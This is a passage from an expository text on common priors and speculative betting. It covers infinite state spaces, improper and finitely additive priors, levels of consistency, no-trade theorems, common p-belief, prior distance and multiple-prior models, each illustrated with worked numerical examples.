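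| States | Weight of each state | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3–6 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 7–14 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 15–30 | 1/8 | 2 |

Every further row also adds 2, so the total is infinite. A common prior would have to be proportional to these weights, so there is none.

Suppose the two people look for an agreeable bet in which person 1 receives $1 in state 1. Person 2 expects to gain in {1, 2} only if person 1 pays him more than $1 in state 2. She expects to gain in {2, 3} only if he pays her more than $2 in state 3, because she considers state 2 twice as likely as state 3. The payments must double again at states 7, 15, 31 and so on. By state 2,047 they exceed $1,000, and they keep growing without limit. If the first payment is a cent instead of a dollar, they only take longer to reach any given amount. So if there is any limit on what people can pay, no bet is agreeable.

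### When the finite theorem survives

In a finite model, two sets of priors with no prior in common have a gap between them, and the proof uses that gap to construct the bet. With infinitely many states, the sets can come arbitrarily close without meeting, so there may be no gap.

In Feinberg's model, dividing the weights of the first 30 states by their total, 8, gives one of person 2's priors, because those states make up whole cells of his partition. Including state 31 and dividing by the new total gives one of person 1's priors. Added up over all states, the absolute differences between the two distributions come to only about 0.016. We can make this sum as small as we like by cutting off the sequence of states later, but as the cutoff moves later the probability of each state tends to zero, so the distributions do not approach a common prior.

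Feinberg proved that the finite theorem still holds under a compactness condition. Roughly, a model is compact if every infinite sequence of states keeps returning close to some state in the model. A closed interval is compact, unlike the whole real line. In a compact model whose types vary continuously with the state, there is either a common prior or an agreeable bet with continuous payments. In 2006, Aviad Heifetz gave a short proof similar to Samet's.

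When the states can be listed one after another, Hellman found a condition that is easier to check. The basic test works if at least one person has finitely many cells. That person's priors are the weighted averages of finitely many types, so if the others' priors get arbitrarily close to them, they must approach a prior that everyone shares.

### Why payments must be bounded

A common prior still rules out an agreeable bet if the payments are bounded. The averaging argument is the same as before, but the sum now has infinitely many terms. An example by Hellman shows that the argument can fail when the payments are unbounded.

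In this example, the common prior gives state 1 probability 1/2, state 2 probability 1/4, state 3 probability 1/8 and so on. The cells are the same as in the email game, so in every two-state cell a person considers the first state twice as likely as the second. One of the bets that his method produces gives person 1 these payments in dollars:

1, −3, 7, −15, 31, −63, …

She expects to gain a dollar in {1} and a third of a dollar in every other cell, since 2/3 × (−3) + 1/3 × 7 = 1/3. He expects to gain a third of a dollar in each of his cells. Weighted by the prior probabilities of her cells, her expected gains average two-thirds of a dollar, so together they seem to expect a dollar from a bet whose payoffs sum to zero in every state.

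The averages do not cancel because the payments grow as fast as the probabilities shrink. Payment times probability is 1/2 in state 1, −3/4 in state 2, 7/8 in state 3 and so on. These numbers have no well-defined sum, so the result depends on how we group them.

Lehrer and Samet prove that an agreeable bet with unlimited payments exists in any infinite model whose meet has one cell, provided that every person's cells are finite and nobody rules out the actual state. This holds whatever else the people believe. Every such group would therefore fail a test that allowed unlimited payments. From here on, a bet must have some limit on its payments.

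### Improper priors

Hellman calls a set of weights like those in Feinberg's model an improper prior. Each state has a non-negative weight, and at least one weight is positive. Each of a person's cells has a finite total weight, and dividing the weights in the cell by that total gives the person's type there. The total over all states may be infinite. An improper prior shared by everyone is called a common improper prior, and if its total is finite, it can be rescaled into a common prior.

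The simplest example is an endless line of separate states, each with a weight of 1. No probability distribution can make all these states equally likely, because their probabilities would add up to zero or to infinity. The weights still determine how likely any two states are relative to each other, so the odds are even in every two-state cell.

Heifetz conjectured that there is no agreeable bet exactly when there is a common improper prior. Hellman proved half of this, that an agreeable bet exists whenever there is no common improper prior. In that case, some finite parts of the model have no common prior, so by the finite theorem there is an agreeable bet on each. Adding these bets with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives a bounded bet that everyone wants to take in every state.

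The other half is false. In Hellman's counterexample, the two people give even odds in every two-state cell of the email game, so equal weights are a common improper prior. Yet they would both accept a bet that gives person 1 these payments in dollars:

1, −1.50, 1.75, −1.875, …

Each payment is larger than the last, so whoever receives money in the second state of a cell expects to gain. The payments never reach $2.

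Dividing this bet by the weights gives an agreeable bet for any other beliefs on the same line, as long as nobody rules out the actual state. When a person calculates her expected gain, the weights cancel, leaving the same sum as before divided by the weight of her cell. The new payments stay below 2/c if every weight is above some positive number c, but they are unbounded if the weights come arbitrarily close to zero.

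No other agreeable bet does better. Each person expects to gain in a cell only if the payment times the weight of the state is larger in absolute value in the second state than in the first, so these products grow in absolute value all along the line. If the weights come arbitrarily close to zero, the payments must therefore be unbounded. So on this line an agreeable bet with bounded payments exists exactly when the weights stay above some positive number.

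Lehrer and Samet prove half of this for all infinite models whose meet has one cell and in which nobody rules out the actual state. If such a model has a common improper prior whose weights all exceed some fixed positive number, there is an agreeable bet.

### Three levels of consistency

Some groups have neither a common prior nor an agreeable bet, so "consistent" needs more than one meaning. For models with countably many states, Lehrer and Samet distinguish three levels of consistency and match each with a condition on bets.

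An ε-prior for a person is a distribution whose differences from one of her priors add up to at most ε over all states. A common ε-prior is an ε-prior for everyone.

| Level | Condition on beliefs | Equivalent condition on bets |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly consistent | There is a common ε-prior for every ε above zero | No bet gives everyone an expected gain of at least some fixed positive amount in every state |
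| Consistent | Common ε-priors can give some cell a probability as many times larger than ε as we like | There is no agreeable bet |
| Common prior | One distribution is a prior for everyone | For some person in some state, the largest expected gain shrinks to zero if the expected losses that others may accept shrink to zero |

Each level includes the one below it in the table. In finite models all three levels are the same, because common ε-priors then approach a common prior as ε shrinks. Lehrer and Samet call the third level strong consistency, but I will call it having a common prior, because "strong consistency" has another meaning later in this section.

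For the first level, suppose a bet with payments of at most a dollar gives everyone an expected gain of at least 10 cents in every state. Each person's expected gain is then at least 10 cents under any of her own priors, and under a common ε-prior it is within ε of its value under one of them. The payments sum to zero, so someone's expected gain under the common ε-prior is at most zero, and ε must be at least 0.10. If there are common ε-priors for every ε, there can be no such bet. The converse follows from the finite proof, because when some ε has no common ε-prior, there is a gap between the sets of priors.

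At the second level, an agreeable bet gives some type an expected gain. If a common ε-prior gives her cell probability q, she adds q times that gain to the group's average, and nobody else subtracts anything. Under a common ε-prior, the group's average gain is at most a fixed multiple of ε, so q is also at most some fixed multiple of ε. Conversely, if every cell's probability is limited in this way, Lehrer and Samet find, for each type, a bet that she expects to gain from and nobody expects to lose on. They then add these bets together in shrinking shares to get an agreeable bet.

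The third level compares gains with permitted losses. Suppose a common prior gives one of a person's cells probability 1/10, and neither she nor the other person ever expects to lose more than a cent. Then she can expect to gain at most 20 cents in that cell. Without a common prior, there is no such limit.

Suppose, for example, that both people consider the two states in every two-state cell of the email game equally likely. Person 1 receives $1,000 in state 1, pays $999.98 in state 2, receives $999.96 in state 3, and so on, with each payment two cents smaller than the last until they reach zero. In every two-state cell affected by the bet, the person whose cell it is expects to lose one cent, while person 1 gains $1,000 in state 1. The first payment could be a million dollars if the payments continued over more states.

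### Two families of beliefs

Lehrer and Samet apply the three levels to the email game's cells. They consider two families of beliefs, one in which state m has weight αᵐ for some positive number α, and one in which it has weight mᵝ for some number β.

| Weight of state m | Common prior | No agreeable bet, but no common prior | Weakly consistent only | Not weakly consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
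| αᵐ | α below 1 | Never | α = 1 | α above 1 |
| mᵝ | β below −1 | β from −1 up to but not including 0 | β = 0 or more | Never |

In the first family, a person in a two-state cell always considers the second state α times as likely as the first. Rubinstein's own game follows this pattern from state 2 onwards, with α equal to the chance that a message arrives, so its players have a common prior. The bet (1, −1.50, 1.75, −1.875, …) shows how the other cases differ. The table gives each person's expected gain from this bet, in dollars, in each of their cells.

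| Value of α | {1, 2} | {2, 3} | {3, 4} | Later cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −0.17 | −0.42 | −0.54 | Losses |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | Gains that halve each time |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | The same gain |

When α is 2, everyone expects to gain at least 67 cents in every state, so the beliefs are not even weakly consistent. When α is 1, everyone still expects to gain, but the expected gains shrink towards zero, and no other bet can keep them above a fixed positive amount.

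The general rule for the first level compares the weight of a state with the total weight up to and including it. Cutting the line after some state and dividing the weights by their total gives a prior for one person, and cutting one state later gives a prior for the other. The two priors differ by twice the last state's share of the total in the longer cut, so the beliefs are weakly consistent if that share gets arbitrarily close to zero. The share is always at least half when α is 2, but when all weights are equal it is 1/m after m states, which approaches zero as m grows.

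In the second family, the odds approach even as we move along the line. When β is −1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Person 2 gives the states in {1, 2} probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and person 1 gives those in {2, 3} probabilities 3/5 and 2/5. The weights shrink to zero, so there is no agreeable bet. There is no common prior either, because the weights have an infinite total. When β is −2, the weights are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their total is finite, so there is a common prior.

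This example also illustrates the second level. If we cut the line after state 1,000 and use weights 1/m, state 1 has a probability of about 13% and the distribution is within 0.0003 of a prior for each person, so state 1's probability is about 500 times the distance. With equal weights, state 1 has a probability of 0.1% and the distance is 0.002, so the ratio is only one half. Cutting the line later makes the ratio as large as we like with weights 1/m, but it stays near one half with equal weights.

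These distinctions can depend on tiny differences in belief. If α is 0.999, people give the two states in a cell probabilities of 0.50025 and 0.49975, and they have a common prior. If α is exactly 1, they give the states even odds and have an agreeable bet. Nobody can measure beliefs that precisely. The first level is more robust, because a bet that gives everyone an expected gain of at least 10 cents on payments of up to a dollar remains attractive if the probabilities in each type change by less than 0.1 in total. An analyst with rough data should look for a bet with a guaranteed minimum expected gain.

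Lehrer and Samet leave open how improper priors relate to the three levels in general. They also note that their proof does not show how to construct an agreeable bet when one exists.

Samet's test by repeated expectations extends to infinite models more easily. Hellman proves that if the meet has one cell and nobody rules out the actual state, there is a common prior exactly when the sequences in all orders approach the same nonzero limit for every bounded quantity that is never negative and not always zero. With equal weights on the endless line, the token that represents the sequence moves ever further away. The expectation of a quantity that is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere therefore shrinks to zero whoever goes first, so the sequences agree even though there is no common prior.

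### Allowing finitely additive probabilities

Ordinary probability theory requires that the probability of an event equal the sum of the probabilities of its separate parts, even when there is an infinite sequence of parts. A finitely additive probability has to satisfy this only when the number of parts is finite, so it can give probability 0 to every state in an infinite sequence and still give probability 1 to the whole sequence.

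*Charges and Bets* (Hellman and Pintér, 2022) showed that these distributions restore the equivalence for any number of states and people. Either there is a finitely additive common prior or finitely many of the people have an agreeable bet, but never both. The proof works because probability cannot vanish when taking limits of finitely additive distributions. In Feinberg's model, the distributions do not approach any ordinary distribution as the cuts move along the line, but they have a finitely additive limit, which is a common prior.

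The theorem requires a stricter definition of an agreeable bet, in which everyone's expected gains stay above some fixed positive amount. This is needed because, with even odds on the endless line, the bet (1, −1.50, 1.75, …) attracts both people in every state even though there is a finitely additive common prior.

Hellman and Pintér also prove that, when people's types are ordinary probabilities, a finitely additive common prior exists if and only if there are common ε-priors for every ε. This condition is therefore equivalent to Lehrer and Samet's first level, and an analyst who finds finitely additive distributions strange can work with common ε-priors instead. For example, in the family αᵐ a finitely additive common prior exists when α is 1 or less.

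### What finite additivity costs

With ordinary probabilities and finitely many states, deriving types from a prior by conditioning and finding a prior by averaging types are equivalent. That can fail when probabilities are only finitely additive. Hellman and Pintér give an example that we can describe with a coin. If it lands heads, a whole number is drawn from an ordinary distribution that gives every number a positive probability, and if it lands tails, from a finitely additive distribution that gives every number probability zero. Anne sees the number but not the coin, and Bob sees neither.

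Every number Anne could see has positive probability if the coin landed heads and zero probability if it landed tails, so she becomes certain of heads. Bob still gives heads probability 1/2. Suppose Bob pays Anne $1 if the coin landed heads and she pays him $2 if it landed tails. She expects to gain $1, and he expects to gain 50 cents. This is an agreeable bet, even though both formed their beliefs by conditioning the same distribution.

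The theorem still holds because Hellman and Pintér define a person's priors as averages of her types' beliefs. Anne's types all give tails probability 0, and no average of them can equal the 1/2 that the original distribution gives, so that distribution is not one of her priors. An analyst who uses finitely additive priors therefore cannot assume that starting from the same distribution rules out bets.

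Ordinary probabilities have a similar problem when every cell has probability zero. In another of their examples, the state is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each of Anne's cells contains one number below 0.9 and one above it. Conditioning on such a pair is undefined, so we can let her give the two numbers equal probability. She then gives the event "below 0.9" probability 1/2 in every state, while Bob, who learns nothing, gives it 0.9. If Anne pays Bob $1 when the number is below 0.9 and receives $2 from him otherwise, she expects to gain 50 cents and he expects to gain 70 cents.

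The result of the test can also depend on which events the model includes. Suppose there are infinitely many pairs of states, and both people always know which pair contains the actual state. Person 1 is always certain of the first state in the pair and person 2 of the second, so they openly disagree everywhere. But suppose the model assigns probabilities only to sets that contain finitely many states or all but finitely many. Giving every finite set probability 0 and every other set in the model probability 1 yields a common prior. No bet is agreeable, because payments in this model must be almost the same in all but finitely many states, while these two people need payments with opposite signs in every pair. If the model allowed bets on more events, such as the set of all first states, they could bet.

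Limiting the events that people assign probabilities to can also leave them without beliefs about each other's beliefs. In an example from Hellman and Pintér's supplement to *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, person 2 has infinitely many types, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. His even-numbered types consider a certain fact possible, and his odd-numbered types rule it out. Person 1 has probabilities only for sets that contain finitely many of his types or all but finitely many. The set of even-numbered types is neither kind, so her beliefs don't include a probability that he considers the fact possible.

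According to *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* (2006), if every set of states counts as an event, there is no universal type space, meaning a single model large enough to represent all the others.

### Extending the full-support test

Morris's stricter test checks for a common prior with full support. The corresponding bet is acceptable if nobody expects a loss and somebody expects a gain. Full support makes little sense when there are uncountably many types, because a distribution cannot give each of them positive probability. In *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, Hellman and Pintér replace full support with a condition they call strong consistency of beliefs.

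To see where the condition comes from, take two people with a common prior p that has full support. The prior is a weighted average of person 1's types, so a type with weight q equals p minus the weighted sum of her other types, all divided by q. Since p is also a weighted average of person 2's types, her type is a combination of his types minus a combination of her own other types. Beliefs are strongly consistent if we can approximate every type of every person as closely as we like by combinations of this form, meaning that any finite list of bounded quantities has nearly the same expected values under the type and the combination. With more than two people, a similar condition applies to every finite group of them.

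In every model, finite or infinite, either beliefs are strongly consistent or there is an acceptable bet, but not both. The argument for one direction is simple with two people. In an acceptable bet, person 1's payment has an expected value of at least zero under each of her types and at most zero under each of person 2's types. Its expected value is therefore at most zero under any combination of his types minus her other types. If such combinations approximate one of her types, that type cannot expect a gain. The other direction uses a separation theorem. The result holds for both ordinary and finitely additive probabilities.

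Hellman and Pintér admit that the definition looks "troubling", and use two models to argue that no shared distribution could replace it. Each model has a copy of the email game's line for every number between 0 and 1, and both people know which line they are on. In the first model, people on every line have the beliefs from Feinberg's counterexample. In the second, they give even odds in every two-state cell. The events are the sets that contain or leave out only countably many states, meaning states that we could list one after another.

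Each model has exactly one common prior, and it is the same in both. The weights on each line add up to infinity, so a common prior must give every line probability zero. It must then give probability zero to any countable set of states, and probability 1 to any set that leaves out only countably many.

In the second model, person 1 can receive $1, −$1, $1, −$1 and so on along one line, with no payments on the others. This bet is acceptable because she expects to gain a dollar in the first state of that line and everyone expects to break even in all the other cells. The first model has no acceptable bet because the payments would have to grow without limit. Once somebody expects to gain, the size of the payment times the weight can never shrink along a line, but the weights shrink to zero.

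The common prior cannot reveal this difference, because it gives each individual line probability zero. An analyst can find it by calculating the weights on one line at a time, which shrink towards zero in the first model and stay at 1 in the second. She should also check which bets her model allows. In the supplement, Hellman and Pintér consider a single line with even odds, where the only events are sets that contain finitely many states or all but finitely many. This rules out the alternating bet, and the same beliefs are strongly consistent.

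## Trade when priors differ or are nearly shared

A group without a common prior has an agreeable bet, but its members won't necessarily trade every time news arrives. Once they have bet as much as they want to, they may have no reason to trade again, even if their priors are very different.

Suppose Alice and Bob both think a poor harvest is as likely as a good one. A report will predict one or the other. Alice thinks it has a 3/4 chance of being right, and Bob thinks 2/3. She has $70, he has $30, and neither minds risk. Before the report comes out, they put all their money in a pot, which Alice wins if the report is right and Bob wins if it is wrong. She expects to gain 3/4 × 100 − 70 = $5, and he expects to gain 1/3 × 100 − 30 = $3.33.

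When the report comes out, Alice and Bob still disagree about whether it is right, but they do not trade. Alice now has money only if it is right, and Bob only if it is wrong, so they could only swap her money in the first case for his in the second. Bob thinks the report is twice as likely to be right as wrong, so he would want at least 50 cents if it is right for each dollar he gave up if it is wrong. Alice thinks it is three times as likely to be right as wrong, so she would pay at most 33 cents.

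Now suppose that, before the report, they could bet only on the harvest. They agree about the harvest at that point, so they don't bet. If the report then predicts a poor harvest, Alice gives a poor harvest probability 3/4 and Bob gives it 2/3, so they bet. Whether news leads to trade therefore depends on what people could trade before it arrived.

In *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade* (1996), Neeman uses this point to reconcile two results. James Dow, Vicente Madrigal and Sérgio Werlang showed in 1990 that news causes no commonly known trade among people with different priors if they could trade on every aspect of the state beforehand. Morris showed in 1994 that news can cause such trade if they could trade beforehand only on the facts that matter to them.

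### Three moments at which people might trade

Morris starts, like Milgrom and Stokey, from an allocation that nobody could improve by trades that depend on the facts alone. He then allows trades that also depend on signals, and asks at three moments whether one could make somebody better off and nobody worse off. His conditions are simplest when people agree about the probabilities of the facts, as Alice and Bob do about the harvest:

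| Moment | Nobody can gain by trading again if |
|---|---|
| Before any signals arrive (*ex ante*) | Everyone has the same prior over facts and signals |
| After each person sees her own signal (*interim*) | People's types have a common prior with full support |
| After all signals become public (*ex post*) | Everyone gives the facts the same probabilities, given all the signals |

If people disagree about the facts, concordant beliefs replace a shared prior. In the middle row, full support is sufficient, but the condition Morris proves necessary is slightly weaker because it may leave out some types.

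Each condition is weaker than the one above it. For example, suppose the report may also be inconclusive. Alice and Bob now agree that a prediction is right three times in four and that an inconclusive report leaves the odds even. But Alice thinks the report has a 20% chance of being inconclusive, and Bob thinks it has a 60% chance.

Before anyone reads the report, Alice and Bob can bet a dollar at even odds on whether it will be inconclusive. Alice expects to gain 60 cents and Bob 20 cents. If Alice then reads the report in private, their types have a common prior, which is Bob's, because she agrees with him about what each report means and her earlier view of how likely each report was no longer affects her beliefs. If their friend Carol reads it instead, Alice and Bob can still bet on what she has read. Once Carol publishes it, Alice and Bob agree about the harvest and have nothing left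 to bet on.

Their first disagreement, about how reliable the report is, would lead to a bet at all three moments.

Competitive markets fall between the last two rows. Morris shows that the interim condition is sufficient, and the ex post condition necessary, for the original allocation to remain a rational expectations equilibrium.

### Trades that must be public or truthful

These conditions assume that a contract can depend on any signal, including one that only Alice sees. If contracts can depend only on the facts and on events that everybody can observe, it is enough that people give the same probability, before the news, to each combination of a fact and a public event. If only Alice will ever see the report, her disagreement with Bob about inconclusive reports cannot lead to such a contract.

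The contract could instead depend on what Alice says she read, but then she needs a reason to tell the truth. In Morris's earlier example, Alice wins $24 if her prediction is right and pays $60 if it is wrong. She expects to gain $3 by passing on the report honestly and to lose $39 by reversing it. The bet works because she trusts the report more than Bob does.

Suppose they swap opinions, so that Alice thinks the report is right two times in three and Bob three times in four. The reverse bet now suits both, with Alice paying $24 if the report is right and receiving $60 if it is wrong. If she is honest, she expects to gain $4 and Bob expects to gain $3. But she would expect to gain $32 by reversing the report, so Bob should refuse the bet.

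Changing the payments does not let both Alice and Bob gain. Any contract that makes Alice want to be honest must reward her for accuracy. Bob expects her to be more accurate than she expects to be, so he expects to pay her at least as much as she expects to receive.

Morris's general condition for ruling out truthful trades before the news is that people's beliefs are a noisy version of concordant ones. In the swapped example, Alice gives a poor harvest probability 2/3 when the report predicts one. This puts 80% weight on Bob's figure of 3/4 and 20% on 1/3, the figure she would give if the report predicted a good harvest, as if she sometimes misread the report. So when contracts must rely on what people say about their own signals, the absence of trade does not show that they have a common prior.

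### Whether differing priors explain speculation

Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, show that speculative trade is impossible even with different priors if it is common knowledge that everyone is rational. Trade becomes acceptable if at least one person assigns even a slight probability to the other being irrational. In their view, the many economists who explain speculation by differences in priors are mistaken.

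The first result makes sense as a claim that people won't trade, so the original allocation must be efficient by their own priors. It cannot mean that people with different priors never bet, since Alice and Bob did. Neeman proves a similar result for people with a common prior, and the argument also works without one.

Suppose each person accepts a trade only if she expects not to lose by it, given what she knows and the states in which the other would accept. As in Milgrom and Stokey's proof, the two could then have agreed in advance to trade in exactly the states where both accept. If either expected to gain, the original allocation was therefore not efficient. This argument requires only that the trade has some chance of happening, not that it is common knowledge.

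The no-trade argument fails if there is a small chance of a mistake. Suppose Bob knows which of two states is actual, and Alice knows only that the first has probability 99%. Under the proposed trade, Alice pays Bob 50 cents in the first state, and he pays her $100 in the second. If Bob is certain to be rational, he accepts only in the first state, so Alice refuses. But if she thinks he would accept by mistake in the second state, she expects to gain 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 0.50, or about 50 cents. Both then accept in the first state, and both expect to gain.

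Trade can occur even if Bob never makes the mistake. Neeman compares such a mistake to one that happens when a trader arrives late at the office and a junior colleague buys an asset instead of selling it. Even if the trader is always on time, other people may trade because they suspect this could happen, or suspect that others suspect it.

Differing priors can still explain a lot of trade. They explain people's first bets, and trade after news they had no way to bet on beforehand. Few markets offer claims on every signal a trader might receive, so trade after such news may be common. Differing priors cannot explain trade among people who have already made every bet they wanted to and who trust one another's judgement.

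The direction of trade can help identify its cause. According to *Disagreement, Information, and Trade*, the direction of trade in a zero-sum setting with a rich choice of contracts depends on people's disagreements, not their private information. If Alice is optimistic about a share and buys it from Bob after reading a report, the same trade could still suit both of them if Bob had read the report instead. They would never both want the opposite trade, provided they take full advantage of their disagreement. So if the buyer and seller switch roles whenever the private information moves from one to the other, differing priors are a poor explanation, and a failure to think about what the other side knows may be a better one.

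### When disagreement is nearly common knowledge

People are rarely certain of one another's beliefs. In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker standard than common knowledge, called common p-belief, which replaces "knows" with "gives probability at least p". An event is common p-belief when everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end.

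As with common knowledge, an analyst can check for common p-belief without going through an endless list of beliefs about beliefs. She looks for a set of states, E, that contains the actual state. Whenever the state is in E, everyone must give probability at least p to E and at least p to the event in question.

For example, suppose there are eleven equally likely states. Person 1's cells are {1, …, 10} and {11}, and person 2's are {1, …, 9, 11} and {10}. The event A consists of states 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. In states 1 to 9, person 1 gives A probability 5/10 and person 2 gives it 4/10. Let E be the event consisting of these nine states. In each of them, both people give E probability 0.9, so their disagreement is common 0.9-belief. It is not common knowledge, because the meet has a single cell and neither person's probability for A is constant across that cell.

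If two people have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common p-belief, the probabilities differ by at most 1 − p. The proof adapts Aumann's averaging argument:

1. Take all the cells of one person that overlap E, and call their union F. Since she knows her own probability for the event, it has the same value, q, in all of these cells. By averaging, q is the prior probability of the event given F.
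2. She gives E probability at least p in each of these cells, so E makes up at least a share p of F.
3. Let r be the prior probability of the event given E. The part of F outside E can move q only a limited way from r, so q lies between pr and pr + (1 − p).
4. The same limits apply to the other person, so the two figures cannot be more than 1 − p apart.

The example reaches the limit exactly, since 0.5 − 0.4 = 1 − 0.9. For the expected value of a quantity, the limit is 1 − p times the difference between the quantity's highest and lowest values, so there is no limit if the stakes are unbounded.

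The same steps work without a common prior if each person uses her own prior. If r₁ and r₂ are the two people's prior probabilities for the event given E, their current probabilities for the event differ by at most (1 − p) + p × |r₁ − r₂|. Gizatulina and Hellman also derive bounds for different priors combined with common p-belief.

Even a disagreement of this kind need not lead to a trade. Suppose person 2 offers to sell person 1, for 45 cents, a claim that pays a dollar if A happens. In state 10, person 2 knows that A has happened and would not sell. Person 1 can therefore infer from his offer that the state is not 10. Her probability of A falls to 4/9, or about 44%, so she refuses to pay 45 cents.

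Neeman argues that common p-belief realistically describes many markets. Two people who shake hands on a deal have common knowledge of it. But traders who send orders to a market maker do not yet know whether they will trade, because the market maker carries out an order only if someone else wants the opposite trade.

High but finite levels of knowledge are a worse substitute for common knowledge, as the long exchanges of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed.

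### Priors that are nearly common

Even if beliefs are common knowledge, people may narrowly miss having a common prior. Hellman's paper *Almost Common Priors* measures how narrowly. For two people, it adds up the absolute differences between a prior of person 1 and a prior of person 2 over all states, choosing the two priors that make this total smallest. Half of that total is the prior distance, which is zero exactly when there is a common prior.

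In Hellman and Pintér's four-state example, where person 2 is certain of state 2 in the cell {2, 3}, the closest priors are

(1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6) for person 1 and (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3) for person 2.

They differ by 1/6 in state 3 and by 1/6 in state 4, so the prior distance is 1/6.

Hellman proves that the prior distance equals the largest expected gain that a bet can guarantee to everyone in every state, if no person's best and worst payments are more than $2 apart. In the example, person 1 can receive 50 cents in state 1 and $1.17 in state 3, and pay 17 cents in state 2 and 83 cents in state 4. Each person then expects to gain about 17 cents in every state. (The best bet found earlier guaranteed 14 cents because it limited the largest payment to a dollar.)

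No bet can do better. Under the distribution halfway between the two closest priors, the two people's expected payments sum to zero. Moving from it to either person's own prior changes that person's expected payment by at most the total difference between the two distributions, which is 1/6. (Payments at most $2 apart can be shifted to lie between −$1 and $1 without affecting this change.) The expected payments under their own priors therefore sum to at most 2/6, so they cannot both exceed 1/6.

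Therefore, if two people's probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities differ by at most the prior distance. The limit on bets matters in practice when the distance is tiny. If it is one in a billion, both people can expect to gain a dollar from the same bet only if the best and worst payments to at least one of them are at least $2 billion apart.

More information never increases the prior distance. Hellman shows that if nobody rules out the actual state and the meet has one cell, a common prior must exist once new information has split cells as many times as there are loops to check. The four-state example from the test of repeated expectations has one loop, so one split is enough. If person 1 learns to tell states 3 and 4 apart, (2/7, 2/7, 1/7, 2/7) is a common prior.

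Hellman suggests that this may justify assuming a common prior in some models, because the people in them may have learned enough before the analysis begins. But once no loops are left, a common prior is not evidence of agreement, for the same reason as with tight partitions.

### People who hold sets of probabilities

All the tests so far assume that each person has an exact probability for every event. Two people whose probabilities differ by even one percentage point should then be willing to bet with each other. In *Sharing Beliefs*, Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999) think real people bet much less than this implies. They consider people who are unsure of the probabilities. Each person has a set of priors and judges a plan by its worst expected result under any prior in the set.

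Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is between 30% and 50%, and Bob thinks it is between 40% and 70%. Ann will buy a claim that pays a dollar if it rains only for less than 30 cents, and will sell one only for more than 50 cents. Bob will buy below 40 cents and sell above 70. No price suits both a buyer and a seller, so they do not bet. If Ann's range were 30–40% and Bob's were 50–70%, she could sell him a claim at 45 cents, and each would expect to gain at least 5 cents.

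Billot and colleagues prove that this holds in general for people who dislike risk and whose total wealth is the same in every state. Giving everyone a riskless income is efficient exactly when their sets of priors share at least one distribution. If they share a prior, we can replace any risky plan with each person's average income under that prior. Nobody's worst case gets worse, and anyone who faced a risk is better off. If they share no prior, a separation theorem like Samet's provides a bet with a positive expected value for each person under every prior in her set. If the stakes are small enough, everyone accepts the bet despite disliking risk.

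Two people can therefore be in a "grey area" between agreeing and disagreeing. Ann's and Bob's ranges differ, but neither has anything to gain from a bet. An analyst can infer less when people do not bet, because people with wide enough ranges will not bet with anyone, however little their views have in common.

Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Multiple Priors*, add private information. Each person has a set of probability distributions in each of her cells instead of a single type. Her collection contains every distribution that, conditioned on any cell to which it gives positive probability, belongs to her set for that cell. It also contains all weighted averages of these distributions. Kajii and Ui prove that there is no agreeable bet exactly when everyone's collections have a distribution in common. If each set contains a single type, this is the basic test from finite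 models.

How people update their sets can matter more than where they started, as one of Kajii and Ui's examples shows. Two people begin with the same set of priors over four states, one for each number t between 0 and 1:

((1 + t)/5, 2t/5, (2 − 2t)/5, (2 − t)/5).

Person 1 has the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and person 2 has {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Suppose that after learning their cell, each person keeps only the prior that gave that cell the highest probability. In {1, 2}, person 1 keeps the prior with t = 1, which makes states 1 and 2 equally likely. In {3, 4}, she keeps the prior with t = 0, which makes states 3 and 4 equally likely. Person 2 keeps t = 0 in {1, 3} and gives state 1 probability 1/3. In {2, 4}, he keeps t = 1 and gives state 4 probability 1/3.

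Person 1 therefore always gives the event {1, 4} probability 1/2, and person 2 always gives it 1/3. This is common knowledge, so they disagree and will bet, although they started with the same set of priors. If they had instead kept all the priors and conditioned each one, person 1's range for the event would have been 1/2 to 1 in both cells, and person 2's would have been 1/3 to 1. Those ranges overlap, and Kajii and Ui show that people who share a set of priors and update every prior never have an agreeable bet, as long as each prior gives every cell positive probability.

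The test also assumes that nobody already holds a risky position. In another of their examples, person 1 gives an event a probability of 0.4, and person 2's range for it is 0.25 to 1. Under an existing contract, person 2 pays person 1 a dollar if the event happens, and she pays him a dollar if it does not. She expects to lose 20 cents, and his worst-case expected loss is a dollar. If they swap sides, she expects to gain 20 cents, and his worst-case expected loss falls to 50 cents. Both prefer the swap even though they started from the same set of priors. An analyst who saw only the swap might conclude that their beliefs were inconsistent, when person 2 was reducing his exposure to a probability he was unsure of.

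## Extending the test from probabilities to decisions

An analyst can often see what people decide, such as whether a doctor operates or whether a detective arrests a suspect, without knowing how likely they think the relevant facts are. A version of Aumann's theorem for such decisions gives the conditions under which two people can have common knowledge that they decide differently.

Bonanno and Nehring retell a story that Aumann attributed to Michael Bacharach. A police chief assigns two detectives, Alice and Bob, to a murder case and forbids them to share information. They went to the same police school, so they would draw the same conclusions from the same clues. The night before each must decide whom to arrest, they meet and tell each other their plans, but not their evidence. If both plans are common knowledge when they leave, they will arrest the same person, even though neither knows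 what the other found.

### The sure-thing principle

The conclusion depends on a principle that Leonard Savage introduced in 1954. If you would make the same decision whether or not some fact holds, you should make that decision even when you don't know whether it holds. Savage's example is a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win or if he knew that the Republican would win, so he should buy it now. If Alice would arrest the butler whatever the blood type of a stain, she does not need to send the stain to the laboratory.

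The principle fails if the decision can affect the fact. The computer scientist Judea Pearl discusses an example by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which the election is for mayor. The businessman thinks that buying the property would help the Democrat win, and he expects the Democrat to be a disaster for the city. He might buy if he already knew the winner, whoever it was, but not buy while the result is open.

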